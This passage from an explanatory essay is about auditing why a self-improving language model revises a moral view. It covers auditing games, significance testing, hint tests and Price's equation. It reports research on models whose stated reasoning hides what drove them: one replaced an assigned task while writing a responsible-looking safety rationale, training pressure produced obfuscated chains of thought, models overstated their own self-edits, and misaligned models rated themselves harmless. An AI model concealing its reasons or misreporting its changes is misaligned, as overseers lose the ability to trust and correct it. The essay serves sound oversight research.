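3. They check each recipe by running it again with the arguments in the pool replaced by flawed ones. With the first judge, the verdict should now stay near 30%. With the second it should still rise to about 65%, because the flaws don't affect the number of hedges. A recipe that fails this check can't enter the game, since the builders don't know its cause either.
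4. They attach the same respectable log entry to every model and give the auditors 40 of them, 20 from each judge.
5. The auditors sort the models by cause. Some teams get only chat access and the log, others also get both sets of weights, and others get the training texts too. Nobody sees the judges or their scores.

A team that guessed at random would sort 26 or more of the 40 models correctly about 4% of the time. Comparing the teams' scores would show how much each kind of access helps.

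The builders would have to remove some easy clues. In half the models, the firmer and better-argued answers should favour the lie, so that the direction of the change isn't a clue. Mixing in a lot of unrelated training data would prevent the artificially clear traces that Minder and colleagues found. The results of Sheshadri and colleagues also suggest using several training methods, because a tool that works on models trained one way may fail on models trained another way.

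A harder problem is that the second judge would probably make models firmer on every subject. A team could then sort the models by asking about cooking, without learning anything about the doctor's lie. The builders should therefore include decoy models that learn firmness from cooking questions but change their view of the lie only through the argument judge. A team that relies on general firmness would misclassify these decoys. Teams could also predict how each model will answer when the patient has no decisions left, a task that only a correct account of the cause is likely to help with.

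If the recipes pass their checks, the builders could use them to make many more models and train an adapter like Goel and colleagues' to answer the question "Why did your view change?" This would be expensive, since their topic adapter needed 4,660 examples. Someone would also have to test whether the new adapter works on any moral question other than the doctor's lie.

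## Whether a recorded revision is a real change

Before looking for the cause of version B's revision, auditors have to establish that the two versions really differ on the doctor question. The log shows a fall from 14 yes answers to 7, but an unchanged model could also give different counts on two occasions. A model could also write a sensible reason for a change that never happened, just as the participants in the park survey justified answers they had never given.

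### What 20 answers can show

Suppose that training changed nothing. The best estimate of the yes rate that both versions share is then 21 out of 40, or 0.525. With that rate, the gap between two sets of 20 answers varies by chance with a standard error of

√(0.525 × 0.475 × (1/20 + 1/20)) ≈ 0.16

The gap is 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35, or about 2.2 standard errors. If nothing had changed, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 2.7% of the time. That is below the usual 5% threshold, but the formula is only approximate for such small samples. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes directly, gives 5.6%, just above the threshold. So these 40 answers don't settle whether anything changed.

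The log also contains a repeat measurement of version B, in which 70 of 200 answers were yes. Comparing this with version A's 14 out of 20 raises z to 3.1. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from version A, which was not measured again. If 140 of 200 answers from version A were yes, z would be 7.0 and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation for the difference. Developers can repeat the measurement on the old version only if they have kept it.

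### Testing hundreds of dilemmas

Auditors who don't know which of a model's views have changed might test 500 dilemmas. At the 5% significance level, they should expect about 25 apparent revisions even if nothing has changed. The model could write a plausible reason for each one, and someone reading the log couldn't tell that all 25 were noise.

The strictest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each dilemma must then pass at 0.05 ÷ 500 = 0.0001, which requires a z of about 3.9. The original 20 answers per version fall well short of this, but 200 would pass easily.

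A less strict method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, limits the expected share of false alarms among the revisions that auditors report. Auditors rank the 500 results from least to most likely under chance, then find the last rank k at which the result's probability is no more than 0.05 × k ÷ 500. They report that result and every result ranked before it. The doctor question, at 2.7%, would qualify only if roughly 270 of the 500 dilemmas gave results at least that unlikely.

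Auditors can save money by screening every dilemma with 20 answers per version, then collecting 200 new answers per version for the dilemmas on which the versions seem to differ. They shouldn't reuse the screening answers, because they picked those dilemmas for their large gaps, and chance will have inflated some of those gaps. But a screen with 20 answers per version would miss a real change from 70% to 35% about four times in ten.

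### Comparing a version with itself

The formulas assume that two measurements of the same model differ only by chance. Auditors can test this assumption by running the whole procedure twice on one unchanged version, since any revision they find must be false. This test doesn't require them to know the right answer to any moral question.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with mathematics problems in *Phantom Gains*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for three rounds on its own solutions, and evaluated it in the same way as a "frozen" copy that did not get this additional training.

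Some researchers try to avoid chance by making the model always choose the most likely next token and taking one answer per problem. With this method, the frozen model still appeared to lose the ability to solve 9 of 200 problems and gain the ability to solve 6 others. One possible cause is that servers process several requests together, which can slightly alter the calculations. In another test, sending requests one at a time reduced the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4.

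The researchers therefore took 128 randomly sampled answers per problem and recorded a change only if the success rate left a band around one half:

½ ± 2 × √(1 ÷ 4k), where k is the number of answers

For 128 answers the band runs from 41% to 59%. For 20 answers it would run from 28% to 72%. Version A's 70% and version B's 35% both fall within that wider band, so this rule would not record a revision. It would record one if each version had 200 answers and the percentages stayed the same.

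Claims that a model has gained a new ability are even less reliable. A common test counts the problems that a model never solved in its first 128 attempts but solved at least once after training. The frozen model met this test on 7 of 25 problems, or 28%, without any training. An auditor could make the same mistake by reporting a new moral view because version A never condemned the doctor's lie in 128 answers and version B did so once. Version A's result is compatible with a true condemnation rate of up to 2.3%.

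Comparing a version with itself once isn't enough to estimate the rate of false gains. Requiring two successes instead of one removed all seven false gains in the first comparison, but that was luck. When Xu and colleagues compared each of their 11 separate evaluations of the untrained model with every other, the false rate averaged 5.8%. Estimates based on only four evaluations ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, and it took nine to get reliably within two percentage points of the figure from all 11.

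They solved this by pooling all 11 evaluations of the untrained model into a baseline of 1,408 answers per problem. They then compared each trained model's count with this baseline using Fisher's exact test, corrected for the number of problems. When they treated each untrained evaluation in turn as a trained one, the test found no changes. This is reassuring, but 11 trials are too few to rule out false alarms in as many as 24% of evaluations.

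These baselines required no extra evaluations because the researchers had trained many models from the same starting model and evaluated that starting model each time. In a self-improvement loop, version A may be the starting point for only one round, so developers would have to run the repeat evaluations separately. They would also need to test for changes in both directions, whereas Xu and colleagues looked only for gains.

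Many changes remained after these controls. On 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, models trained with either of two forms of self-training no longer solved at least 88 that they had solved before, compared with about 8 for a frozen model. In one case, the number was 106, even though average accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points. Self-training can therefore cause real losses that don't show up in an average, and the same could happen to a set of moral views.

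A real change may still be an accident of one training run. When researchers repeated one self-training method with different random seeds, the model lost the ability to solve 0.55, 1.53 and 1.33 problems for each problem it newly solved. If developers retrained version A several times on the same texts and its view of the doctor's lie usually did not change, the argument in those texts could not fully explain version B's revision.

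Changes in style can also look like changes in ability. One model learned from a wordier teacher, and the share of its answers that hit the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. This made it appear to have lost the most ability when it had improved the most. Version B might similarly discuss the patient's situation at such length that it never reaches a verdict, so auditors should count unfinished answers separately instead of treating them as a no.

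The experiment tested only one family of models, and only on mathematics. For success rates based on many sampled answers, the measured noise closely matched the standard formula's prediction, so the arithmetic for the doctor example should be a fair guide as long as the testing conditions stay the same.

### New wordings and known changes

Giving a model the same sentence 200 times measures how it responds to that sentence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts can change when someone retells the same dilemma, so a shift on one wording may be weak evidence about the model's view of the lie.

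Suppose auditors write the doctor question in six ways. If the yes rate falls by 35, 41, 28, 33, 38 and 29 percentage points, the average fall is 34, with a margin of error of about 5. If it falls by 35, 4, −6, 9, 2 and −2 points, the average is 7, with a margin of about 15. The first wording gives a 35-point fall in both cases, but only the first case shows a revision. Auditors should also swap the order in which the question offers "permissible" and "not permissible", in case one version of the model has become more likely to pick the first option.

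Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested self-interest with 30 questions, each worded six ways, about whether a model declines resources or powers its task doesn't require. Answers to different wordings of the same question tend to be correlated, which made the variance of some comparisons up to three times what it would be if the answers were independent. Kaplan therefore calculated margins of error by resampling whole questions.

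Kaplan checked the test by measuring each of 40 model configurations twice and comparing the two results. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 cases, the number expected by chance, so the test passed.

Kaplan also checked that the test detects changes of known origin. He finetuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and compared them with a copy trained only on correct answers. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the rate at which the model declined extra resources fell by 5 percentage points when a quarter of the answers were harmful, 15 when half were, 30 when three quarters were and 43 when all were. Developers could calibrate a moral test the same way, by training several copies of version A on texts, each copy with a larger share of answers that condemn the lie.

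An audit should also report the smallest change its test can detect. Kaplan defines this as 2.8 standard errors, the size that a test at the 5% level would find 80% of the time. For self-interest, it was between about 3 and 11 percentage points, depending on the model and its settings. For the doctor question, with 20 answers per version, it is about 44 points, more than the change in the log. A "no change" entry based on 20 answers per version would therefore be very weak evidence that nothing had changed. Detecting a 10-point change would take about 390 answers per version.

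When Kaplan found no change, he reported how large a change could have gone undetected. The model trained on data in which three-quarters of the answers were harmful stayed within 3 points of its comparison model when it reasoned before answering, but showed the 30-point fall with reasoning switched off. In a separate experiment, a few sentences of reasoning reduced the measured change by about four fifths. Auditors should therefore measure a moral view with reasoning on and off, and record which setting produced each figure. They should also run both versions on the same server, because Kaplan's readings of an unchanged model differed by up to 3 points between servers.

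Averaging over all 500 dilemmas would avoid correcting for multiple tests, but it could hide a revision. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score for seven dispositions fell by only 2.6 points, well within the noise, while self-interest fell by about 18. On a new set of questions, self-interest fell by 12 points. A smaller fall of roughly this size is expected when a disposition is chosen because its first result was large.

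Kaplan tested two small models and used no moral dilemmas. The training was also designed to cause harm, so the results don't show how much self-training would typically change a model.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

When a model edits its governing text, a log can show every changed word, so an auditor doesn't need statistics to confirm that the text changed. But Stroganov's experiment with models that repeatedly edit their governing text suggests that their answers may hardly change.

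Six models each started with an empty system prompt. In every round, a model tested its draft in conversations with a copy of itself, then either discarded the draft or committed it with a handover message to its successor. It could also declare "convergence", meaning that further changes wouldn't help. Otherwise, most runs stopped after 20 rounds, though Stroganov let one continue to 101.

The models worked under three sets of instructions. In "freedom" mode they had no goal, in "happiness" mode they had to make themselves happier, and in "improvement" mode they had to create a better version of themselves and decide what "better" meant. Each model completed three runs in each mode, for a total of 54. Models declared convergence in 15 of 18 freedom runs, 9 of 18 happiness runs and 7 of 18 improvement runs, but the rate differed more between models than between modes.

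To find out whether the committed changes were improvements, Stroganov took questions that the models had used as tests in improvement mode. The same model answered each question under the old prompt and under the new one. That model, running on the old prompt, then chose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it. It saw each pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it picked the same answer both times.

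| Model | Runs with declared convergence | Drafts rejected | New prompt better | Old prompt better | Choice changed with order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 71.6% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68.2% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18.1% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 15.8% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 43.8% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 3.6% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

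Gemini-3 Pro was no longer available, so the audit covered the other five models. The new prompt won 18 of 76 comparisons and the old one won 16. In the remaining 42, the judge's choice depended on the order of presentation. The Claude models did best, but mostly on their first commit, which was compared with an empty prompt. Together they made only three later changes. Of the six resulting comparisons, two favored the new prompt, two favored the old one, and two were undecided.

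GPT-4o's 20 undecided comparisons don't prove that its answers stayed the same. If GPT-4o had chosen at random, it would have picked the same answer twice in about half of the comparisons, and the chance of 20 reversals would have been about one in a million. It evidently chose by position, which could have hidden small differences. The audit also tested which answer was better, not whether the verdict had changed, and two equally good answers could disagree about the doctor's lie.

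The models' explanations for their changes were much more confident than these results justify. In one step, Grok-4 added little more than "health literacy" to a list and called the result "a genuine step forward". Stroganov searched 631 commit explanations, evaluation notes and convergence declarations for any recognition that a test result might be due to chance, and found none. The models typically judged a draft on one conversation per test and never repeated a test to see whether the result held.

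Reading only the prompts can mislead an auditor about whether a model's behavior changed. GPT-4o kept its prompt at 200 to 300 words in its longest run, and about 30% of the distinct words were new at each step, but the blind audit detected no effect on the answers. In 22 of the 54 runs, the prompt at some point lost all its vocabulary for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. One Claude Sonnet 4.5 run ended with the eight-word prompt "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The prompt doesn't mention helpfulness, but that isn't evidence that the model stopped being helpful.

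The stated values changed less than the wording of the prompts. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs of every model, usually from the first prompt. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without any self-written prompt. Each model's final prompts were slightly more similar to its own answers than to the other models' answers. In the loop, the models may mostly have put into words values they already had from earlier training.

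Most of this evidence concerns the wording of the prompts, and only the blind audit tested the models' behaviour. The experiment also edited the models' prompts, not their weights, and three runs per condition are too few to estimate rates precisely. Still, the experiment shows that a model's confident description of a revision is poor evidence that its behaviour changed.

### What would settle it for the doctor's lie

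Before collecting any answers, the auditors should decide how large a change would matter, say 10 percentage points. They could write the question in 20 ways and put each wording to each version of the model 20 times, for 400 answers per version. Half the questions would offer "permissible" first. Both versions would run on the same server with the same length limit, once with reasoning on and once with it off. The auditors would also repeat the whole measurement of version A at least nine times.

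Suppose 68% of version A's answers are yes, compared with 36% of version B's. If the margin of error is 8 points and no two measurements of version A differ by more than that, the revision is real for that setting. If the auditors had picked the doctor question out of 500 dilemmas, the difference would also have to appear in new answers and remain significant after a correction for the number of dilemmas they retested. To learn whether the training texts reliably produce the change, they would need to repeat the training with at least three random seeds.

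If the versions differ by 2 points with a margin of 5, the auditors can conclude that any change is smaller than the 10 points they cared about. If they differ by 9 points with a margin of 12, there could be no change or one larger than 10 points, and the auditors need more wordings or more answers. Until they collect them, the log should list the revision as unconfirmed, and its stated reason shouldn't be used to justify any later revision.

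## Whether the reasons a model states are the ones that moved it

Suppose the larger measurement confirms that version B accepts the doctor's lie less often than version A did. The reason recorded in the log is the patient's remaining choices, and the auditors need to know whether that reason contributed to the change. A stated reason is faithful to the extent that it describes what produced the answer. (In the reflective equilibrium score, the same word meant loyalty to one's initial commitments.) Most research on faithfulness concerns the chain of thought that a model writes before a single answer, so it covers only part of the auditors' question.

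### Planting a hint

Nobody can look up a model's true reason to compare it with the stated one, but a researcher can plant a cause of her own. In a hint test, she asks a question once normally and once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and she checks whether the reasoning mentions it:

disclosure rate = switched answers whose reasoning admits using the hint ÷ all switched answers

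Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023. One of their hints was a set of worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). Models followed the pattern and wrote fluent explanations that did not mention it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. These models often disclosed the hint in only 1 to 20% of cases, according to the summary in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026).

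Newer results are higher and vary widely. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 models with openly available weights and found that they disclosed the hint in 7,161 of 10,276 switched answers, or 69.7%. These are the rates for eight of the models:

| Model | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% |
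| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% |

The difference between the two sets of results doesn't show that models became honest between 2025 and 2026. Chen and colleagues had also tested DeepSeek-R1, so newer models can't explain the whole difference. The rates also depend on the scoring method. Young used a judge model for the rates in the table, but a second method raised the average to 82.6% and reversed the order of the two OLMo models, giving the smaller one 80.2% and the larger one 71.9%. An auditor who quotes a disclosure rate should therefore say how the researchers decided what counts as an admission.

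Disclosure rates are harder to measure on moral questions because the answers already vary from one sample to the next. Suppose version B approves of the lie in 70 of 200 answers on a blank form, and in 120 of 200 when the box for "permissible" is already ticked. The tick changed about 50 answers, but nobody can tell which 50 of the 120. If 30 of the 120 mention the tick, the disclosure rate could be as high as 60%, if all 30 are among the changed answers, or as low as zero, if all 30 would have been approvals anyway.

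A model's stated reasoning can leave out the cause of its behavior in different ways. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) classified the reasoning of models that had departed from an assigned task. GPT-4o's reasoning mostly discussed the document's structure and never mentioned what had overridden the task. Claude's typically contained a responsible-looking safety assessment, with no mention that it had replaced the task. A reader without the original instructions would probably have found nothing wrong with Claude's reasoning.

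### Cutting the reasoning short and inserting errors

Hint tests are designed to detect influences on a model's answer that its written reasoning omits. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues introduced tests for written reasoning that has no effect on the answer.

In one test, the researcher cuts the chain of thought off early and makes the model answer. For the doctor question, she could ask for a verdict before the first sentence of reasoning, then after one sentence, then after two. If version B approves of the lie 35% of the time at every stage, the written reasoning isn't changing the verdict. The stated reasons could still be accurate, because the patient's choices may have affected the model's activations while it read the question, before it wrote any reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites research in which models settled on an answer before they wrote any reasoning.

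In another test, the researcher inserts an error into the model's reasoning and lets the model continue. She might replace "Her remaining choices depend on knowing the truth" with "She has no choices left to make." If the verdict stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on that sentence. If the model approves of the lie more often, the sentence affects its verdict. Sometimes the model will correct the error in its next sentence. She should count those cases separately, because the correction shows that the model is not ignoring its stated reasoning.

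The position of the error also matters. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes one experiment in which corrupting a step stopped having any effect about 70 to 85% of the way through the text. An auditor who altered only the last sentence would conclude that the reasoning had not affected the answer, even if the first half had determined it.

A model can pass these tests and still fail the hint test. For example, Version B might depend on both its sentence about the patient's choices and the ticked box, but not mention the box.

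### Tasks that a model can't do without writing

The case for trusting the chain of thought is strongest when the model needs it to reach the answer. A model does a limited amount of computation for each word fragment. If a problem takes more steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so a reader can see steps the answer depended on. Using a hint such as a ticked box takes no intermediate steps, so a model can do it without leaving a trace in the text. Hint tests may therefore make reasoning look less reliable than it is on hard problems. Lanham and colleagues found that the written reasoning's influence on the answer varied greatly between tasks.

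A model can answer the doctor question in one word, so it doesn't need to reason in writing. Auditors could make the case more complicated by describing twelve patients, each with different wishes and different decisions left to make, and asking which of them the doctor should tell first under five hospital rules. The model would probably have to work through the patients in writing, and an auditor could check each step. But the text might still not reveal why the model read a vague rule strictly for one patient and loosely for another.

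### Reasons given before and after a verdict

Reasoning before deciding changes models' moral verdicts. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The model had to choose which of two groups to save, each with one to five people. The groups differed in age, gender, social status or fitness. The model reasoned before deciding in one condition and gave its reasons after deciding in the other.

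A judge model sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight were consequentialist, meaning that they concern outcomes, such as saving more lives or saving the person with longer to live. The other eight were deontological, meaning that they concern duties and rules, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. The researchers then subtracted the deontological share from the consequentialist share. The difference averaged 0.052 for reasons given before the decision, a split of about 53 to 47. For reasons given afterwards it was 0.230, or about 62 to 38. (The paper's abstract describes the earlier reasons as favouring duties, but on average they were close to balanced.)

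Samway and colleagues suspect that the explanations models give after deciding are rationalizations. They suggest that models which decide first rely on associations from training and then construct an outcome-based defence. But the decisions also differed, so the two sets of reasons explain different choices. When the groups were of unequal size, models that reasoned first scored 0.792 on a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, and models that decided first scored 0.641. A model that decides first might save one child instead of two elderly men and then cite the child's longer life expectancy, a consequentialist reason that may also be why it chose the child.

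A fairer comparison would use only the dilemmas in which a model made the same choice in both conditions. Researchers could then swap the ages and check whether the model's choice still matches its stated reason. Across the models in the study, reasons given before a decision were more closely correlated with it than reasons given afterwards. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that the earlier reasons are more faithful, but acknowledge that they can't establish causality.

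The reason in the doctor log is of the later kind, because version B wrote it when a developer asked why its answers had changed. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly a known answer steers the reasoning that a model writes to reach it. At each word fragment, they compared the model's uncertainty about the next fragment with and without the answer in view:

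anchoring = average of (uncertainty without the answer − uncertainty with the answer)

A high value means that the answer guided the text even where the text never mentions it. Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end reduced the number of words the reasoning shared with the answer, but it increased the anchoring. Peng and colleagues think this happened because a model has to keep track of an answer in order to avoid it.

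They used general questions from a chatbot comparison site and a small model, so the effect may differ for moral views. Still, the result suggests that developers who ask version B to explain its revision "without simply defending the new verdict" might get an explanation that sounds more neutral but depends on the verdict even more. Peng and colleagues got better results by having the model first write an outline of steps, such as planning and inference, without the answer's content. But their goal was better training text, and an explanation that depends less on the verdict isn't necessarily the true one.

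### Reasons that almost any model would give

Version B's reason would be more informative if models gave such reasons only when those reasons had influenced them. For *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six dilemmas, including one about a doctor telling the truth. A judge model graded the reasoning by the six stages that the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg proposed for human moral development. The stages run from avoiding punishment at stage 1, through respect for rules and social order at stage 4, to universal principles at stage 6.

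Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the responses, compared with about 20% for people. Asking a model to reason step by step, or to play a moral philosopher, made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this pattern "moral ventriloquism". They suspect that training teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development behind it. Even if they are wrong about development, the result matters for the log, because if nearly every model talks about dignity and autonomy, version B's remark about the patient's choices does little to distinguish one cause from another.

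Kasat and colleagues also compared the stage of each justification with the stage of the action the model chose. The two broadly matched, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, but some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, consistently gave high-stage justifications for lower-stage choices. These mismatches may come from the grading, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons rather than actions. A person can refuse to lie to a patient out of fear of punishment or out of respect for her autonomy. Even when the stages match, this doesn't show that the stated reason produced the action.

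Another way to judge moral reasoning is to check whether each step follows from the one before. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5 and two open models answer 1,200 moral questions in four written steps. For each step, a scoring model divided 100 points among five ethical theories, including utilitarianism, Kant's ethics of duty, and virtue ethics. The highest-scoring theory changed in 55.4 to 57.7% of transitions between steps, and it stayed the same throughout in only 16.4 to 17.8% of responses.

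These switches are often small. The leading theory received 36 points on average, so a move from 36–34 to 34–36 would count as a switch. The wording of the prompt may also have caused some switches, because all three models turned to utilitarianism at the step with the instruction to consider "multiple perspectives". Switching may not be a fault, either. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, answers matched the benchmarks' labels 60.8% of the time when models reasoned in steps and chose their own theories, but 53.4% when they had to stick to one theory.

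Huang and colleagues also report a "faithfulness" score, which sounds like what the auditors need but measures something else. The scoring model decided whether each switch was logically justified and how confident it was:

score for a response = average over its switches of (1 if justified, otherwise 0) × confidence

A response with no switches automatically received a score of 1. The three models averaged between 0.185 and 0.191, and nearly all of that comes from the automatic scores. For GPT-5, 17.8% of responses had no switches, which contributes 0.178 of its 0.188 average. The remaining responses averaged about 0.012, so the scoring model can't have confidently approved many switches.

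Three trained annotators judged 94.4% of a sample of switches to be justified. The study therefore leaves it unclear whether most switches are justified or hardly any are. Even an agreed figure would show only that the steps make sense to a reader, not that they led the model to its answer. For example, in an earlier test in the same study, a rater scored the reasoning steps of six OpenAI models for ethical soundness. All six models averaged above 80 out of 100, but higher scores did not reliably go with more accurate answers on any of the three benchmarks.

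Huang and colleagues found signs of the theories inside the two open models. They could estimate the mix of theories in a step better from the activations than from the step's position alone. But they recorded those activations at the end of each written step, when the text was already influencing them.

### Explaining an answer and explaining a change

All of these studies examine why a model gave an answer. A revision also raises the question of why this version answers differently from the last. People often confuse the two questions, but a perfectly faithful explanation of an answer can be wrong about why the answer changed.

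Suppose version B had done better on the log's test case. It approves of the lie 35% of the time when the patient has choices left, and 55% when she has none. Its statement that it objects because of her choices is then true, at least in part. The auditors run the same two cases on version A:

| | Choices left | No choices left | Effect of her choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A accepts the lie | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
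| Version B accepts the lie | 35% | 55% | 20 points |
| Change between versions | −35 points | −35 points | 0 points |

The patient's choices affected version A's answers exactly as much as version B's. Something else lowered both rates by 35 points, and a judge that favors flat refusals would have that effect. If a new concern for her choices had caused the revision, the fall should be concentrated in the first column. For example, version A might accept the lie 70% and 72% of the time, and version B 35% and 70%. The relevant figure is the difference between the two changes, which would be 33 points instead of zero. With 200 answers for each of the four rates, its margin of error would be about 12 points.

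Version B can't make this comparison by introspection. It can't see version A's answers unless somebody puts them in the prompt, and it has no memory of the training round, which changed its weights without leaving a record it could consult. It can examine the question it is given and, to some extent, its own tendencies. When a developer asks why its view changed, it can only produce a plausible history, much as the people in the park survey explained ratings they had never given. A model that edits its own prompt is better placed to explain a change, because it may have the old text, the new text and the test results in its context when it writes its reason.

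Samway and colleagues provide a real example of how a new version's reasons can mislead. They compared four models before and after a round of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In three of the models, the stated reasons shifted from consequences towards duties. For Tülu 3 70B, the share of reasons about consequences minus the share about duties fell from −0.07 to −0.12, yet the model's score for saving the larger group rose from 0.80 to 0.88. That rise is hard to explain from reasons that refer less to outcomes.

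A model that gives duty-based reasons for favouring the larger group may be consistent, because the researchers counted the idea that all lives have equal value as a duty-based reason, and that idea also favours the larger group. Alternatively, the training data may have rewarded certain choices and certain phrases independently. The model's stated reasons fit both explanations, so we would need the training data and further experiments to tell which is right.

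### Noticing a change without knowing its cause

Models can sometimes describe tendencies they acquired in training, which might seem to reduce the problem. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) finetuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, and other copies on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Both kinds of training can make a model broadly harmful, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then tried to reverse the damage by training the same models on correct trivia answers or secure code.

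At each stage, they measured harmfulness with 320 provocative prompts and kept the worst of ten responses to each. They also had the models rate themselves as harmless or harmful in four ways. In one of these, the model answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a trait. On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages over the three sizes were:

| Training material | Stage | Measured harm | Self-rated harm |
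|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | After wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Trivia | After correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Code | After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Code | After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The original models averaged 0.07 for measured harm. Across all 15 versions, the rank correlation between measured and self-rated harm was 0.79, so the self-ratings are informative. They are least reliable in the second row, where the models still gave many harmful responses but rated themselves as nearly harmless. A developer who relied on these self-ratings would have thought the repair more successful than it was.

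Each model version in this experiment rated only its present self. The researchers, not the models, found the change by comparing the ratings, and they didn't ask any version why it differed from its predecessor. The ratings couldn't have revealed the cause, because training on wrong trivia and training on insecure code both led models to call themselves more harmful. Vaugrante and colleagues add that the training may have taught the models to describe themselves as harmful without any introspection.

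The trivia models' answers to a standard moral questionnaire also shifted significantly, then shifted back after the corrective training. The researchers know that the first shift came from training on wrong answers to trivia questions, which contain no argument about care, loyalty or fairness. If a developer had asked one of these models to justify the change, any moral argument it offered would have explained the cause poorly. Goel and colleagues' adapters show that models can be trained to report certain hidden changes, but nobody has trained models to report the causes of moral revisions.

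### How training changes the reasoning text

Training in a self-improvement loop also shapes the chain of thought, which can become less informative even if nobody intends it. Developers already knew that penalising suspicious reasoning may teach a model to hide bad behaviour. One proposed safeguard is to show the judge only the final answer. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026) found two ways this can still fail.

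Training a model to write safe-looking answers may also lead it to write safe-looking reasoning, for two reasons. First, the same weights produce both, so what the model learns about answers may generalize to its reasoning. Second, each word fragment depends on those before it, so safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking answer more likely. When that answer earns a high score, training reinforces the reasoning that preceded it.

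Suppose the judge in the doctor example reads only the verdicts and prefers firm ones. Chains of thought that list exceptions tend to end in hedged verdicts, and those that mention only the patient's choices tend to end in a flat no. Over many rounds, the exceptions could disappear from the reasoning. An auditor would then read a clean argument from the patient's choices to the verdict, with no sign that the judge had favoured it because the verdict sounded firm.

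Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't necessarily keep its stated reasoning faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning on correctness alone lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points while accuracy held steady. Drori and colleagues developed two countermeasures that improved both task performance and monitorability (how easily a reader can detect bad behaviour from the reasoning).

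Auditors can apply a faithfulness result only to the version that researchers tested. If version A disclosed its use of hints 80% of the time, version B might not, so developers need to repeat the test after each round of self-improvement.

### How much weight a stated reason deserves

A stated reason is evidence about the cause of a revision only if models give it more often when it is the cause than when it isn't. Auditors can express this as a ratio:

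odds after reading the reason = odds before × P(model states it | it was the cause) ÷ P(model states it | something else was)

Suppose the auditors think the argument about the patient's choices and the judge's preference for firm wording are equally likely to have caused version B's revision. If models moved by the argument cite the patient's choices 90% of the time, and models moved by the judge's preference cite them 80% of the time, then seeing version B cite them raises the probability that the argument was the cause from 50% to only 53%. If the 80% were 30% instead, the probability would rise to 75%.

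Nobody has measured these two rates for moral revisions. The uniform reasoning that Kasat and colleagues found suggests they are probably close, so for now a stated reason should barely change an auditor's opinion about what caused the revision. A reason the model wrote before its verdict deserves somewhat more trust as an explanation of that verdict, particularly if cutting or altering the text changes the verdict. But this doesn't make it better evidence about what happened in training.

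Developers could estimate the two rates with the models from the auditing game, where one group changed its view after training with a judge that assesses arguments and another after training with a judge that counts hedges. They would ask every model why its view had changed and compare how often each group cites the patient's choices. This is a hint test with the hint planted in training instead of the prompt. If both groups gave the same reasons equally often, developers could stop treating the stated reason as evidence of what caused the change.

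It would still be useful as a hypothesis, because auditors could use it to choose which cases to compare. The reason in the original log has already failed one such comparison, so auditors needn't give it any weight as an explanation of the change unless a better test supports it.

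## Whether reasons survive training or selection alone moves the views

The judge's choices alone might explain version B's revision. On this hypothesis, a model's moral view moves towards whichever verdict the judge keeps more often, regardless of the reasons in the answers. Anyone who knew the verdicts and the judge's choices could then forecast the revision without reading the reasons.

### Selection and transmission

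Biologists have a similar problem when the average member of a population changes between generations. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains an equation that George Price devised for such changes. It compares the average of some characteristic z among "parents" with its average among their "offspring":

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + average of (w × Δz)

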